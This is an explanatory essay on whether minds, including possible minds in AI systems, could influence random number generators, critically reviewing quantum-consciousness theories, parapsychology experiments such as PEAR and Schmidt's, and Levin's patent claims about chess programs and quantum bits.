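Cutter recognizes that chip design is a problem for this argument. If a soul must be free in the sense that nothing determines its choices, a machine that cancels out small fluctuations may be unfit for a soul. He answers that a soul might reason and act without that kind of freedom, and that some future computers may not be deterministic. Existing computers can already run nondeterministic programs, such as one that reads a hardware random number generator at each decision.

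### Classical bits and quantum states

Federico Faggin, who led the design of Intel's first microprocessor, believes that consciousness is a quantum phenomenon. In the theory he developed with the physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano, a conscious experience is a pure quantum state, the most complete description of a system that quantum mechanics allows. D'Ariano and Faggin (2020) interpret the outcome of a quantum operation as free will, because nobody can predict it even in principle.

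D'Ariano and Faggin argue that experience has to be quantum partly because it is private. Anyone with access to a classical bit can copy it, but no device can copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum state is private in something like the way an experience is.

Their theory makes physics depend on consciousness, so it is not standard interactionist dualism. But Faggin describes a mind that acts through a body. He told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera (2023) that consciousness can communicate with the physical world through a living organism. In an interview with Vikas Shah, he said that it resides in a field that controls the body.

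The argument from privacy shows at most that ordinary bits can't be experiences. It doesn't explain why a quantum state should feel like anything, or why such a state would need a living body to affect the world. A photon at a half-silvered mirror can also be in a pure state whose measurement outcome is unpredictable. D'Ariano and Faggin might call that outcome a free choice, but the choice would belong to the photon, and the program would receive only an ordinary bit.

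### What random bits add

The physicist Roger Penrose thinks consciousness depends on something no computer can do. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson sums up Penrose's themes as Gödel, quantum gravity, microtubules and uncomputability. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can recognize such truths, so their brains must do something no program can.

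Random bits would not provide this ability. Suppose a program uses 20 random bits and gives the right answer more than half the time. An ordinary program can run it with each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences and take the most common answer. This takes much longer but needs no randomness. The same method works for longer sequences, so random bits can make a program faster or less predictable, but they can't enable it to solve a problem that no deterministic program can solve. Penrose therefore looks for physical effects that no program could calculate, and proposes that quantum gravity produces them in the brain's microtubules.

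A dualist could answer that bits are no longer random if a mind chooses them. A mind that knew a truth no program could prove might encode it in the generator's output. But the generator would then only transmit what the mind already knew.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that ordinary quantum randomness has anything to do with free will. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms. He doesn't think that replacing the atoms with a pseudorandom simulation, and leaving everything else unchanged, would change whether the robot has free will.

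Aaronson thinks free will would need what economists call Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign agreed probabilities. In his example, if a software bug appears only when a random number generator returns 3456, the programmer can calculate how rarely that will happen. If it appears only when a user types 3456, she can't, since that may be the one number the user cares about. Aaronson explores the idea that brains amplify unmeasurable quantum details of the early universe, which would make some human choices unpredictable in this stronger sense.

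He then raises an objection to his own idea. Suppose a computer runs a deterministic AI program that can pass for human in conversation. A gerbil runs around in a box across the room, and sensors turn its movements into bits that the AI uses to choose between equally good options. If intelligence and Knightian uncertainty together give a system the capacity for freedom, the AI has that capacity while the box is connected and loses it when someone unplugs the box. That seems absurd, and it is hard to see why moving the source of uncertainty into the brain's synapses would make it less absurd.

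Aaronson answers that the gerbil is easy to replace. Someone can connect another gerbil, or an ordinary random number generator, and the AI still runs the same program. In a brain, it may be impossible to replace the source of uncertainty without changing how the person thinks. He regards this as a question for neuroscience and does not claim it is true.

A programmer can replace a hardware random number generator with a pseudorandom algorithm, and the rest of the program runs as before. This is a good reason to think that the generator does not give a program a mind. A mind the machine already had could still use the generator, just as a driver can steer with a detachable wheel, but the dualist would have to explain where that mind came from.

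### Which mind goes with which chip?

Suppose two people decide at the same moment to raise a hand. Something has to explain why each decision raises that person's own hand and not the other's. Location usually explains which physical cause has which effect. If two people fire guns at once, each bullet hits whatever is in its path. But location can't connect a mind to its body if the mind has no location. Philosophers call this the pairing problem, and Jaegwon Kim used it to argue against immaterial souls.

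Cutter thinks the union of soul and body consists at least partly in direct causal connections between them, in one direction or both. This doesn't explain why a particular soul has those connections with a particular body. A dualist could say that a law of nature joins a soul to any system with the right organization, or accept each pairing as a basic fact. With people, at least, there is little doubt about which body is involved.

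With a language model, it isn't even clear what the body would be. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, splits each copy across eight GPUs, and has each copy handle 100 conversations at once. There could be one mind for each GPU (8,000 minds), each copy (1,000) or each conversation (100,000), or a single mind for the whole service. A single GPU holds only part of the model and computes only fragments of an answer. A conversation may move to a different server between messages. A mind for the whole service would be having 100,000 unrelated conversations at the same time.

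One copy of the model is probably the best candidate for having a mind. Its parts work together closely, which fits Cutter's suggestion that the right functional organization may be enough for a soul. But companies start and stop copies as demand changes. If a company stops a copy at night and restarts it on other GPUs in the morning, the same mind may have moved, or a different mind may have replaced it. Cutter points out that if an AI has a soul, there is a fact about which happened.

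The random number generators make the pairing harder still. The GPUs do the model's calculations, but the hardware generator that supplies the seeds is often in the server's main processor, and the operating system shares its output among many programs. In that case, one copy's mind would have to be joined to a circuit that takes no part in the model's calculations, and not to the identical circuit in the next server.

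Several minds could also want different things from the same generator. Suppose ten conversations each had their own mind, and the software used one 32-bit seed for all ten. If each mind wanted an answer with a probability of 0.1, about one seed in 10 billion would satisfy them all. There are only 4.3 billion seeds, so the chance that at least one would work is about 35 percent. If none did, at least one mind would fail to get its answer, however much influence it had.

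Engineers could avoid these conflicts by giving a single copy of a model a hardware random number generator that nothing else uses. A dualist would still have to explain what joins the mind to that circuit.

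## Do human minds influence random number generators?

Experimenters have directly tested whether an outside mind can influence an electronic random number generator. They ask volunteers to wish for certain bits and count how often the bits match the wish. Parapsychologists call the claimed effect, which is detectable only in statistics, micro-psychokinesis, the influence of intention on random microscopic events.

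### Schmidt's lamps

Helmut Schmidt built his first generator to test whether people could predict random events. His paper *Precognition of a Quantum Process* describes a fast electronic switch with four positions. After the volunteer pressed a button, the switch kept running until a Geiger tube registered an electron from a sample of radioactive strontium-90, which took about a tenth of a second on average. The position where the switch stopped determined which of four lamps lit.

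For psychokinesis, he needed only two outcomes. Psi Encyclopedia's *Psychokinesis Research (Overview)* describes a box with nine lamps in a circle, controlled by a generator in another room. A counter alternated between 1 and 2 a million times a second, and an electron's arrival determined which number it gave. The volunteer tried to make the light travel around the circle in a chosen direction. Each result depended on a single electron from strontium-90, and quantum mechanics does not determine when an atom of strontium-90 decays, so this generator was an unusually good candidate for a site of mental influence. But a mind would have had to control the electron's timing to within a millionth of a second.

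Schmidt first looked for people who seemed promising, then tested them in formal experiments of fixed length. Fifteen selected volunteers got 50.9 percent of the bits in the direction he expected, with odds of about 1,000 to 1 against chance. Two especially successful people later got 52.4 percent, with odds of 10 million to 1. Psi Encyclopedia's *Helmut Schmidt* puts his typical scores at just under 52 percent. Selecting people this way is legitimate if their preliminary scores don't count toward the final result. But critics objected that Schmidt had not taken the precautions needed to rule out fraud.

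Schmidt also tested whether people could influence bits that already existed. A generator recorded its bits on two identical tapes as clicks in the left or right ear, and he locked one tape in a safe. A volunteer then listened to the other and tried to hear more clicks on the right. Of 832 blocks of clicks, 54.6 percent had more on the right, and the tape in the safe still matched the one played. As with his experiment on seeds, a real effect of the volunteer's effort would have had to act on the past.

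### Twelve years at Princeton

The largest program of this kind was Princeton Engineering Anomalies Research (PEAR), a laboratory in Princeton University's engineering school. *Correlations of Random Binary Sequences with Pre-Stated Operator Intention* (Jahn, Dunne and colleagues, 1997) covers its first 12 years of experiments.

PEAR's main generator amplified noise from a semiconductor junction and turned it into positive and negative pulses. It then counted how many pulses matched a fixed pattern that alternated between positive and negative. This canceled any steady drift in the voltage. It also made mental influence harder, because to raise the count, a mind would have had to favor a positive pulse at one moment and a negative one a thousandth of a second later.

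Each trial consisted of 200 bits, so the expected count was 100. A volunteer sat in front of the machine without touching it and tried for high counts in some runs and low counts in others. In baseline runs, they tried not to influence it. The computer recorded the volunteer's intention before each run. The 91 volunteers completed 2,497,200 trials, or about 500 million bits.

The average count was 100.026 in the high runs, 99.984 in the low runs and 100.013 in the baseline runs. On average, intention seemed to shift the count by 0.021, or about one bit in 10,000. The gap between the high and low runs was 3.8 times the typical chance variation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the intended direction about 7 times in 100,000.

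The baseline runs make this result less convincing. The high runs beat them by only about 1.15 times the scatter expected by chance, which is unremarkable. Most of the gap between the high and low runs came from the low runs. Only 52 percent of the volunteers finished with their results in the intended order, though a few people with large databases could have accounted for the overall effect.

Jahn and colleagues also reported similar effects when volunteers were thousands of miles away, and when they tried to influence the machine days before or after it ran. In another experiment, people seemed to shift 9,000 plastic balls left or right as they fell through a wall of pegs. If so, tunneling would have no special role. The falling balls might still get their randomness from quantum effects, as Albrecht and Phillips argued for billiard balls.

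PEAR found no effect with purely deterministic generators. In 158 million bits from a software algorithm, the result went against the volunteers' intentions by 0.65 standard deviations, whereas PEAR's usual effect would have produced a shift of about 2.6 in the intended direction. This fits a dualist theory that requires undetermined events, but it conflicts with Schmidt's report that people could influence a deterministic display through its seeds.

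### Three laboratories try again

In 1996 PEAR joined with groups in Freiburg and Giessen, Germany, to repeat the main experiment. *Mind/Machine Interaction Consortium* (Jahn, Dunne and colleagues, 2000) reports the results from 227 volunteers. Each laboratory ran 250 series, each with 1,000 high, 1,000 low and 1,000 baseline trials. The laboratories agreed beforehand that the main measure would be the difference between the high and low runs.

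The average shift in the intended direction was 0.0034 per trial, about a sixth of PEAR's earlier figure. This was 0.6 times the scatter expected by chance, while an effect of the earlier size should have given about 3.6 times. All three laboratories found small differences in the intended direction, but none was close to significant. The consortium called the result a "stark failure to replicate".

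The consortium then searched the data for other patterns and reported several, including unusually low variation between trials and differences between types of feedback. It compared these with 5,000 computer simulations and judged that, together, they were well beyond what chance would produce. But none was the effect the experiment was designed to test, and researchers who can divide data by sex, laboratory, feedback and length of run have many chances to find something odd.

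The new experiment also used a different noise source. According to Jahn and colleagues, the manufacturer's description of the old one implied quantum tunneling, while the new one used thermal noise in resistors. The laboratories chose the new generator because it was simple, portable and fairly cheap. They had reason to expect it to work, because earlier research, including PEAR's own, suggested that the source of physical noise made no difference. A defender of tunneling who argues that the change removed the effect would have to reject those results, including the ones with falling balls.

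### What happens when you add the studies together

*Examining Psychokinesis* (Bösch, Steinkamp and Boller, 2006) combined the results of 380 studies in a meta-analysis and found a statistically significant but very small effect. Without the three largest studies, an average of 50.0286 percent of bits matched people's intentions.

Smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Publication bias, in which successful experiments are more likely to be published, can produce this pattern even when no effect exists. A study of 10,000 bits needs 51 percent hits to exceed chance by two standard deviations, while a study of a million bits needs only 50.1 percent. If researchers mostly publish results that meet this threshold, the published small studies will show larger effects.

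*Examining Psychokinesis* tested this explanation by simulating studies with no real effect and "publishing" them according to how statistically significant their results were. The simulation produced a small overall effect, larger effects in small studies and wide variation between studies, as in the real data. The simulation required 1,544 unpublished studies, about four for every published one.

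Radin, Nelson and colleagues replied in *Reexamining Psychokinesis* that publication bias on this scale was implausible. They surveyed an online group that included many of the experimenters and found an average of one unreported study each, which suggested about 59 missing studies. They also pointed out that results varied much less between studies in the simulation than in the real data.

These are reasonable objections, but a survey of people in the field depends on their memory and candor. It also misses subtler kinds of selection, such as stopping an experiment after a good run or reporting the most successful of several measures. The extra variation could come from real psychological differences or from differences in the experiments' quality.

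Their main argument was that the effect need not be the same for every bit. They contrasted 1,000 trained meditators, each trying to influence one important bit, with a single student asked by a bored experimenter to influence 1,000 bits in a millisecond. Both experiments produce 1,000 bits, but the meditators might have far more influence. On this view, each study should reach about the same level of significance however many bits it uses. The published studies roughly fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if there were no effect and researchers published the results that passed a fixed level of significance.

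The largest studies help to exclude a constant influence on each bit. PEAR tested a generator that ran 10,000 times as fast as its earlier ones. According to Radin and colleagues, these experiments produced 454 billion bits, over 320 times as many as all the other studies in the meta-analysis combined. At PEAR's earlier rate of one bit in 10,000, the result would have been about 140 standard deviations above chance. Instead, it was 4.03 standard deviations from chance in the direction opposite to the volunteers' intentions, a shift of about three bits in a million.

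Radin and colleagues take this as evidence that psychokinesis exists but depends on the generator's speed. But nobody had predicted the reversal, and an effect of three bits in a million could come from a subtle fault in the experiment. Later experiments with similar procedures gave ambiguous results on whether fast generators reverse the effect.

Others on both sides of the debate criticized the meta-analysis. Kugel, in *A Faulty PK Meta-Analysis*, accused it of serious errors in selecting and coding studies. *On blowing trumpets to the tulips* (2006) argued that it was nearly impossible to draw any conclusion from this research, and disputed the claim that even a tiny effect would be fundamentally important.

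### Pictures chosen by photons

Maier, Dechamps and Pflitsch (2018), in *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, tried to settle the question with one large experiment. They recruited 12,571 people online in Germany, Spain and Italy. Each person listened to a two-minute relaxation exercise and then saw 100 pictures, accompanied by pleasant or unpleasant piano chords. Before each picture, a quantum random number generator on the university's server sent a photon along one of two paths, and the path determined whether the picture was pleasant or unpleasant. The researchers expected relaxed, optimistic people to see more of the pleasant ones.

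Participants saw pleasant pictures 50.02 percent of the time. The researchers used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. They had decided to stop collecting data when the factor reached 10 in favor of either hypothesis, and it ended at 10.07 in favor of no effect.

What this result excludes depends on the effect size assumed in the rival hypothesis, which gave a 50% chance of a shift larger than about half a percentage point. An effect like the one Schmidt reported for his first group would have been 20 times the usual scatter. PEAR's shift of one bit in 10,000 would have been less than a quarter of the scatter, so this experiment could not have detected it. The participants also weren't asked to influence anything, unlike those in most earlier studies.

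Fourmilab, a website, has run a larger set of tests online since January 1997, in which people choose a goal and try to bias a sequence of random bits towards it. Of 673,651,712 bits, the number that matched the goal was 664 more than half, an excess of 0.05 standard deviations. At PEAR's rate, the excess would have been about 70,000 bits, or 5.4 standard deviations. Nobody supervised the participants, so a believer could argue that they weren't trying hard enough.

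### Effects that fade

Maier and Dechamps (2018) had earlier tested whether smokers would see more cigarette-related pictures than chance predicts, in *Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*. Their first study found a Bayes factor of about 66 in favor of an effect. They then preregistered a second study, recording its plan and prediction in advance, and found a Bayes factor of 11 against an effect.

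The obvious explanation is that the first result was a fluke, but some theorists predict that psychokinesis will fade when researchers try to confirm it. Walter von Lucadou, a German physicist and parapsychologist, argued that a dependable effect could carry a signal that quantum mechanics forbids, so the effect must disappear or turn up in some other measure. Maier and Dechamps recognized that if real effects vanish on replication, an experimenter can't tell them from false ones.

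Maier and colleagues proposed that the effect rises and falls in waves that gradually die away. They fitted such a wave to the running total from their 12,571 participants, and it went up and down more than twice as often as the wave they fitted to a simulated experiment with no participants. They acknowledged that they had adopted the hypothesis only after collecting the data, and they did not claim the result as evidence of psychokinesis. In a 2018 commentary on *Intentional Observer Effects on Quantum Randomness*, the physicist Hartmut Grote also pointed out that the pattern was found after the data were collected. Maier, Dechamps and Schiepek responded in *Reply to Grote H. (2018)* (2021).

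The comparison is also weak because a running total always wanders, and each point on its graph shares nearly all its data with the point before it. Two sequences of fair coin tosses would wander differently too. To show that people make a difference, the researchers would need to choose the measure in advance and compare the human data with many simulated experiments.

Duggan reports in *Moritz Dechamps* that a later review of 32 experiments found clear differences over time between human and simulated data. Psi Encyclopedia also describes a wider move toward preregistration and measures other than the average, such as how much the results vary. Preregistration should make such findings easier to judge, provided the experimenters specify the exact pattern they are looking for before they see the bits.

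*Mind and matter correlated in a matrix* (Flores and Rapazote-Flores, 2024), one of the newer experiments, uses an online game to look for correlations between several measures of a player's behavior and several measures of a random number generator's output. The comparison with control sessions is a strength, because about five of every 100 unrelated pairs of measures will pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. But a correlation that could appear in any of the pairs would not let a player obtain a particular bit. The study was published on Qeios, an open-review platform, while the PEAR reports and the smokers' study appeared in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which specializes in unconventional claims. Independent laboratories that don't expect an effect would need to repeat such work before it could outweigh the failed replications.

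### Sending a yes or a no

If these effects were real and steady, a person could use them to answer a question by majority vote, with 1s counting as "yes" and 0s as "no". The sample-size formula gives the number of bits needed for the answer to be right 99 percent of the time.

| Claimed effect | Share of bits that match the wish | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's two best volunteers | 52.4% | 2,300 |
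| Schmidt's first group | 50.9% | 17,000 |
| Meta-analysis without the three largest studies | 50.0286% | 17 million |
| PEAR's first 12 years | 50.0104% | 125 million |

Schmidt's generator produced about one bit a second, so his best volunteers would have needed about 40 minutes to signal a single yes or no through it. PEAR's generator ran about one 200-bit trial a second, and the same answer would have taken a week of continuous effort. A faster generator would shorten these times only if the influence on each bit stayed the same, and PEAR's own high-speed experiments contradict that assumption.

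In a program that acts on single bits, PEAR's effect would change about one decision in 10,000. No user would notice this, and an ordinary software bug would be a far greater risk to a bank or casino.

The American inventor Scott Wilber nevertheless obtained patents on devices meant to respond to mental influence. Patent examiners mainly consider whether an invention is new, not obvious and properly described, and they don't normally build and test it, so a patent is not evidence that a device works. A simple demonstration would be convincing. Someone else would choose "yes" or "no" at random, the user would try to send that answer to the device, and its output would match far more than half the time.

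### If the effect were real

A reliable effect would be a major discovery in physics, since the Born rule gives no reason for bits to match anyone's wishes more often than chance.

Even if wishes did affect a generator, that would not show that the mind is nonphysical. A wish goes along with brain activity, and a physicalist could say that this activity affects the generator through an undiscovered physical process. This would add a law to physics but preserve causal closure. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Schmidt attributed psychic effects to a quantum system in the brain rather than a nonphysical force. To support dualism, an experimenter would have to show that the bits followed a person's wishes even when brain activity stayed the same, and nobody knows how to change what someone wants while keeping their brain activity fixed.

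Grote (2015) points out that a correlation between intention and a machine's output need not mean that one causes the other. Edwin May's "decision augmentation theory" proposes that people unconsciously sense the future and start the machine just before a favorable run of bits. The generator would then behave exactly as physics predicts. Jahn and colleagues reject this theory because under it, people should also be able to pick a lucky moment with a deterministic generator, and PEAR's volunteers apparently could not.

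PEAR's claims about distance and time would also fit poorly with Eccles's theory, which links each mind to particular parts of one brain. If a volunteer could affect what a machine thousands of miles away had produced a week earlier, it would be hard to tell whether the volunteer or the experimenter had caused the effect, since the experimenter usually wants the experiment to succeed too. An experimenter could reduce that doubt by having a computer choose the intended direction at random and show it only to the volunteer until the bits were recorded.

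## Has anyone tested whether a program can influence a random number generator?

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, reported in *Coupling of Rational Agents to Quantum Processes* (2016) that chess programs, neural networks and simulated creatures changed the output of quantum random number generators. One reason he gave for testing software instead of people is that experimenters can make a thousand copies of a program or remove parts of it, which they can't do with a volunteer's mind. The document is a patent application, so its data didn't have to pass peer review. It also treats the human experiments as proof that people can influence such generators, but the failed replications make that doubtful.

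Levin first applied for a patent in 2010. Trea's *Michael Levin*, a list of his patents, shows grants in 2015 and 2020 to a company called Mind Over Matter AI. The original *Coupling of Rational Agents to Quantum Processes* claimed a system whose agent "exerts intent" on a quantum process and so alters its output. The first claim of a granted version of *Coupling of rational agents to quantum processes* instead covers a program that anyone could run even if no such influence existed. The program uses quantum bits to choose between a better and a worse task, repeats this with pseudorandom bits and compares the entropy of the two streams.

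### The chess experiment

At each turn, Levin's chess program ranked its legal moves and took one bit from a commercial USB generator. The program played its best move if the bit was a 1 and had to play a worse one if it was a 0. Levin reasoned that the program "intends" to win, in the sense that it processes information in pursuit of a goal, so any influence it had should produce extra 1s.

The experiment had five phases. In phases 1 and 5, the generator ran without a game. In phases 2 and 4, a game ran but didn't use the bits. The bits decided the moves only in phase 3. The operators set the experiment to start at a time they didn't know, which Levin hoped would limit their influence on it.

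A strength of this design is that everyone knows in advance which bit would help the program. Its main weakness is that a 1 always allowed the better move, so if the generator drifted toward 1s for some ordinary reason, the program would appear to have influenced it.

Levin analyzed the output with ENT, standard software for testing random numbers. ENT groups the bits into bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255. Fair bits should give an average byte of 127.5, and extra 1s should raise that average. Entropy measures how evenly the bytes are spread over the 256 values, with a maximum of 8. The chi-square figure is the percentage of fair sequences that would be spread at least as unevenly.

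| Phase | Use of the bits | Entropy | Average byte | Excess of 1s (%) | Chi-square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no game | 7.9988 | 127.5821 | 0.0145 | 86.2870 |
| 2 | game ignores them | 7.9986 | 127.4676 | 0.0396 | 23.9428 |
| 3 | they decide the moves | 7.9985 | 127.6082 | 0.0267 | −2.4456 |
| 4 | game ignores them | 7.9985 | 127.3401 | −0.0385 | 2.9972 |
| 5 | no game | 7.9988 | 127.6299 | 0.0110 | 73.6531 |

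Levin labels the fifth column "Percent Bit FM" but doesn't explain the term. It probably means the amount by which the share of 1s differed from half.

### Too few 1s

Levin concludes that the program made the generator produce significantly more 1s than 0s, but his controls showed effects that were as large or larger. Compared with phase 3, the average byte was higher in phase 5, when no game was running, and the excess of 1s was larger in phase 2, when the game ignored the bits.

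He doesn't say how many bits he collected, but the entropy gives a clue. Even perfectly random bytes never spread themselves quite evenly, and a short sequence falls further below the maximum than a long one. For N random bytes, the average shortfall is about

8 − H ≈ 255/(2N ln 2),

where H is the measured entropy. If we assume that the bytes in phase 3 were otherwise random, their shortfall of 0.0015 implies a sample of about 120,000 bytes. The average of that many bytes typically strays from 127.5 by about 0.21. In phase 3 it strayed by 0.11, or half as much, and about 30 percent of fair sequences would have an average at least that high.

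The excess of 1s is also small enough to be chance. In 120,000 bytes (960,000 bits), chance typically shifts the share of 1s by 0.05 percentage points, nearly twice the reported shift of 0.0267. If every bit decided one move and the program made 40 moves per game, the excess would have given it one extra best move in about 94 games.

That leaves the chi-square column, which Levin relies on most. A probability can't be negative, so the −2.4456 in phase 3 is an error or uses a sign convention he doesn't explain. The most likely reading is 2.4456 percent. Entropy and chi-square measure nearly the same unevenness, so together they give a second estimate of the sample size. With the minus sign removed, all five phases fit a sample of about 140,000 bytes, which suggests the sign is a mistake. This fit also means that the entropy column is hardly independent evidence.

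A result of 2.4 percent is mildly unusual, but phase 4, when the game no longer used the bits, had a result of 3.0 percent. Levin suggests that the influence persisted, much as an animal keeps up a trained behavior for a while after the rewards end. If so, the influence changed direction, because phase 4 had fewer 1s than 0s. Two values this low among five phases would occur by chance about once in 120 experiments. Since one of them came from a control, a temporary irregularity in the generator would explain them at least as well as influence from the chess program would.

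An uneven spread of bytes wouldn't have helped the program anyway. Some byte values can be more common than others while 1s and 0s remain equally frequent, and the program needed 1s.

Levin also reports that the program had no effect on a pseudorandom generator, but he gives no figures for this comparison.

### Damage, grass and mutations

In another experiment, Levin trained a neural network to sort signals into two categories. Every few steps, a bit determined whether the software damaged the network by scrambling some of its values. Levin plotted the running average of the bits against an envelope marking the 1 percent significance level. The average stayed inside the envelope while the bits had no effect on the network and went well outside once they controlled the damage. This did not happen when the bits came from a pseudorandom generator.

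The running average of a fair sequence has a 1 percent chance of being outside the envelope at any single moment, but a roughly 15 percent chance of going outside at least once between the 100th bit and the 10,000th. A fair test would have fixed the number of bits beforehand and used only the final average.

The simulated creatures gave a much stronger result. They competed for virtual grass, and random bits controlled how fast they moved and how far they could see. Some used quantum bits and others pseudorandom ones. In 71 percent of the runs, one kind died out early, and in 91.1 percent of those cases it was the pseudorandom kind. Levin doesn't give the number of runs, but at least 45 must have ended in an early extinction, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 91.1 percent. Even if there were only 45, the odds against the pseudorandom kind dying out in 41 or more of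 them by chance are about 200 million to 1.

Chance is a poor explanation for this result, but an ordinary difference between the two kinds of creature would explain it well. Levin says a similar simulation used rand(), a basic pseudorandom number function in many programming languages. In some old versions, the lowest bit of its output simply alternates between 0 and 1. Creatures with repetitive numbers might search for grass less efficiently. The program might also have scaled the two kinds' numbers differently or moved one kind first. Levin could have checked this by giving the losing creatures a better algorithm, or by giving both kinds quantum bits recorded earlier.

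The second simulation turned out differently. Creatures starved if they ate too little and split in two if they ate enough, and at the end those with quantum bits were older but fewer. Levin concluded that their intent to stay alive had brought them enough food to survive but not enough to reproduce often. If there had been more of them, he could have said that their intent had brought them more food. To be a test, the experiment needed a prediction of which outcome the creatures would "want".

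Levin also ran genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution. Each started with 30 to 50 candidate solutions to a curve-fitting problem, kept the best 10 percent, and mutated and recombined them to make the next generation, for up to 1,000 generations. Random bits determined where the mutations occurred. He reports that quantum bits led to better solutions sooner. A genetic algorithm can do well or badly by chance with any source of random numbers, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many searches he ran, which he doesn't report.

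He also found that the entropy of the quantum bits fell below its maximum only while the search was using them. But he doesn't say how many bits he collected before, during and after the search, and shorter sequences have lower entropy on average. If he collected fewer bits during the search, the entropy would have fallen without any influence.

### Tied moves in Go

In the chess experiment, the program had a preferred move. Levin also tested whether quantum bits could help a program that couldn't tell which choice was better. He used the board game Go, and whenever the program gave its two best moves the same score, a random bit determined which one it played.

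Over 500 games, the chi-square probability was 0.869 percent for the quantum bits and 25.0 percent for the pseudorandom ones. Fair bits are equally likely to produce any value from 0 to 100 percent, so the average is 50 percent, not the 25 percent that Levin says is expected by chance. A value of 0.869 percent or less is unusual, but it measures irregularity in the bits, and Levin doesn't report whether the quantum bits won more games.

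He then played 200 games and measured the entropy per bit, which can't exceed 1.

| Source of bits | Average entropy | Standard deviation | Average number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom | 0.96 | 0.04 | 125.90 |
| Quantum | 0.98 | 0.02 | 125.92 |

Levin says that the two averages differ significantly, and they do. If each covers 200 games, the gap is about six times the scatter expected by chance. But the pseudorandom bits have the lower entropy, so they are less random than the quantum bits. Levin concludes that the program influenced only the quantum generator, whereas this table suggests that something was wrong with the pseudorandom one.

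Both averages are suspiciously low. If Levin calculated entropy from the numbers of 0s and 1s, sequences of 126 fair bits should average about 0.994. He may have measured longer patterns, which would lower the expected value, but by the same amount for both sources.

### A consciousness test that can't fail

Levin proposes using the method as "a new Turing Test for AI". He says a system has real mental intentions if it can shift a quantum generator toward its own goals. Several of his programs passed, but two that he calls the XOR game and the LIFE game failed, which he took to mean that they lacked intent.

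Levin also uses these failures as a control, arguing that if the experimenters were causing the effect, it should have appeared with every program. But chance would also produce successes with some programs and failures with others. Levin lists the average, entropy, serial correlation (whether each number helps to predict the next) and chi-square as possible signs of influence. Entropy and chi-square nearly duplicate each other, so these amount to about three separate tests. With a 5 percent threshold for each, a program with no influence would pass at least one about 14 percent of the time. If Levin tested eight such programs, there would be a 71 percent chance that at least one appeared to have intent.

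Levin treats the failures as facts about the programs rather than as possible evidence against the hypothesis, so no result could show that programs don't influence generators. His definition of intent makes this worse. He says a system has intent if it tends toward particular states, even without being aware of it. By that definition, a thermostat has intent, and so does a chess program before anyone connects it to a generator. A failed test therefore can't show that a goal-seeking program lacks intent.

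A reliable effect also wouldn't show whose mind was responsible. If people can influence generators, as Levin believes, the experimenters might have produced the results themselves. Starting the experiment at an unknown time wouldn't prevent this if PEAR was right that volunteers could affect a machine days before or after it ran.

### Levin's later views

No independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Levin still believes that nonphysical things affect the physical world, but he no longer seems to think they must act through quantum events. In Thoughtforms Life's *Conversation with Darren Iammarino #1*, he argues that mathematical facts already affect the physical world. For example, the number e helps explain why some machines behave as they do, although it is not a physical object. He says this kind of interaction "doesn't require quantum anything".

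Levin's position there depends on his definition of a cause as the best and most useful explanation of why one thing happened and not another. The value of e may count as a cause in that sense, but it doesn't make a generator produce more 1s for a chess program that needs them. When asked about quantum randomness, Levin wondered what lies behind it and said he had no idea. He also said he distrusts using random behavior as a baseline, because random choices sometimes solve problems better than expected, and his laboratory is trying to measure this.

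### Quantum bits in neural networks

Computer scientists have compared quantum and pseudorandom numbers for reasons unrelated to minds. A neural network needs random starting weights, so the source of these numbers could affect how well it learns. *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators* (2019) describes training 50 otherwise identical networks on each dataset. Half began with quantum random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, and half with pseudorandom ones.

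Its conclusion, as quoted in *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers on the initialization* (2021), was that the two sources "do inexplicably produce different results". But two groups of 25 networks will nearly always differ somewhat by chance. If accuracy varies by one percentage point from network to network, the group averages will typically differ by 0.28 points, and about one comparison in 20 will show a gap of more than 0.55. Comparing several kinds of model on several sets of data makes at least one such gap much more likely.

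The 2021 study examined a more ordinary cause, bias in the hardware. Its random numbers came from a real quantum computer that favored some values over others. For comparison, it used an unbiased quantum generator, an ordinary pseudorandom generator, and a pseudorandom generator with the same bias as the quantum computer. The last control matters most because it separates the effect of bias from the effect of a quantum source. The study concluded that pseudorandom generators seem able to mimic the bias, so quantum hardware may not be necessary to get the same results. It did not try to repeat the 2019 experiments.

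Neither study tests mental influence very well, because the software sets the starting weights before training, when the network has no learned goals.

The physicist Andreas Schilling proposes a comparison in which random events continue throughout learning. In *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, he suggests that an unknown principle may create order in complex systems by acting within the limits of quantum uncertainty. A mind that picked quantum outcomes would have the same effect, though he doesn't say the principle is a mind.

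To test the idea, Schilling would build two identical neural networks, one with quantum generators at its sensitive points and the other with pseudorandom ones. Both would get the same training and run at the same speed. If the quantum network consistently learned faster or more accurately, something beyond known physics might be helping it. He would also place the generators far apart and connect them with ordinary wires so that they could not share a fragile quantum state.

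He expects the two streams of bits to look equally random in any single experiment, and patterns to emerge only over a longer time. If the quantum network still did better in that experiment, the useful bits must have arrived at the moments when they could help. Researchers could detect this by recording how each bit changed the network's error.

If accuracy varied by half a percentage point between networks, the comparison would need about 1,250 networks of each kind to detect a true difference of a tenth of a point with five-standard-deviation confidence. Schilling gives no sample size and doesn't mention blinding or a plan registered in advance.

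He suggests that existing memristor networks could offer early clues. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, and its physical noise can help a network learn. But memristor networks calculate differently from ordinary software, so a better score would not show that quantum randomness was the reason.

### A robot with a quantum computer

Nirvanic, a Canadian company, has used a quantum computer to control a robot. Its founder, Suzanne Gildert, has a doctorate in experimental quantum computing and previously worked on humanoid robots. Nirvanic conjectures that consciousness comes from deeper physics, including quantum processes. It says its strongest evidence is that living things resist decay and seem not to follow the normal rules of physics. This evidence is weak because organisms resist decay by using energy from food or sunlight, which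 physics allows.

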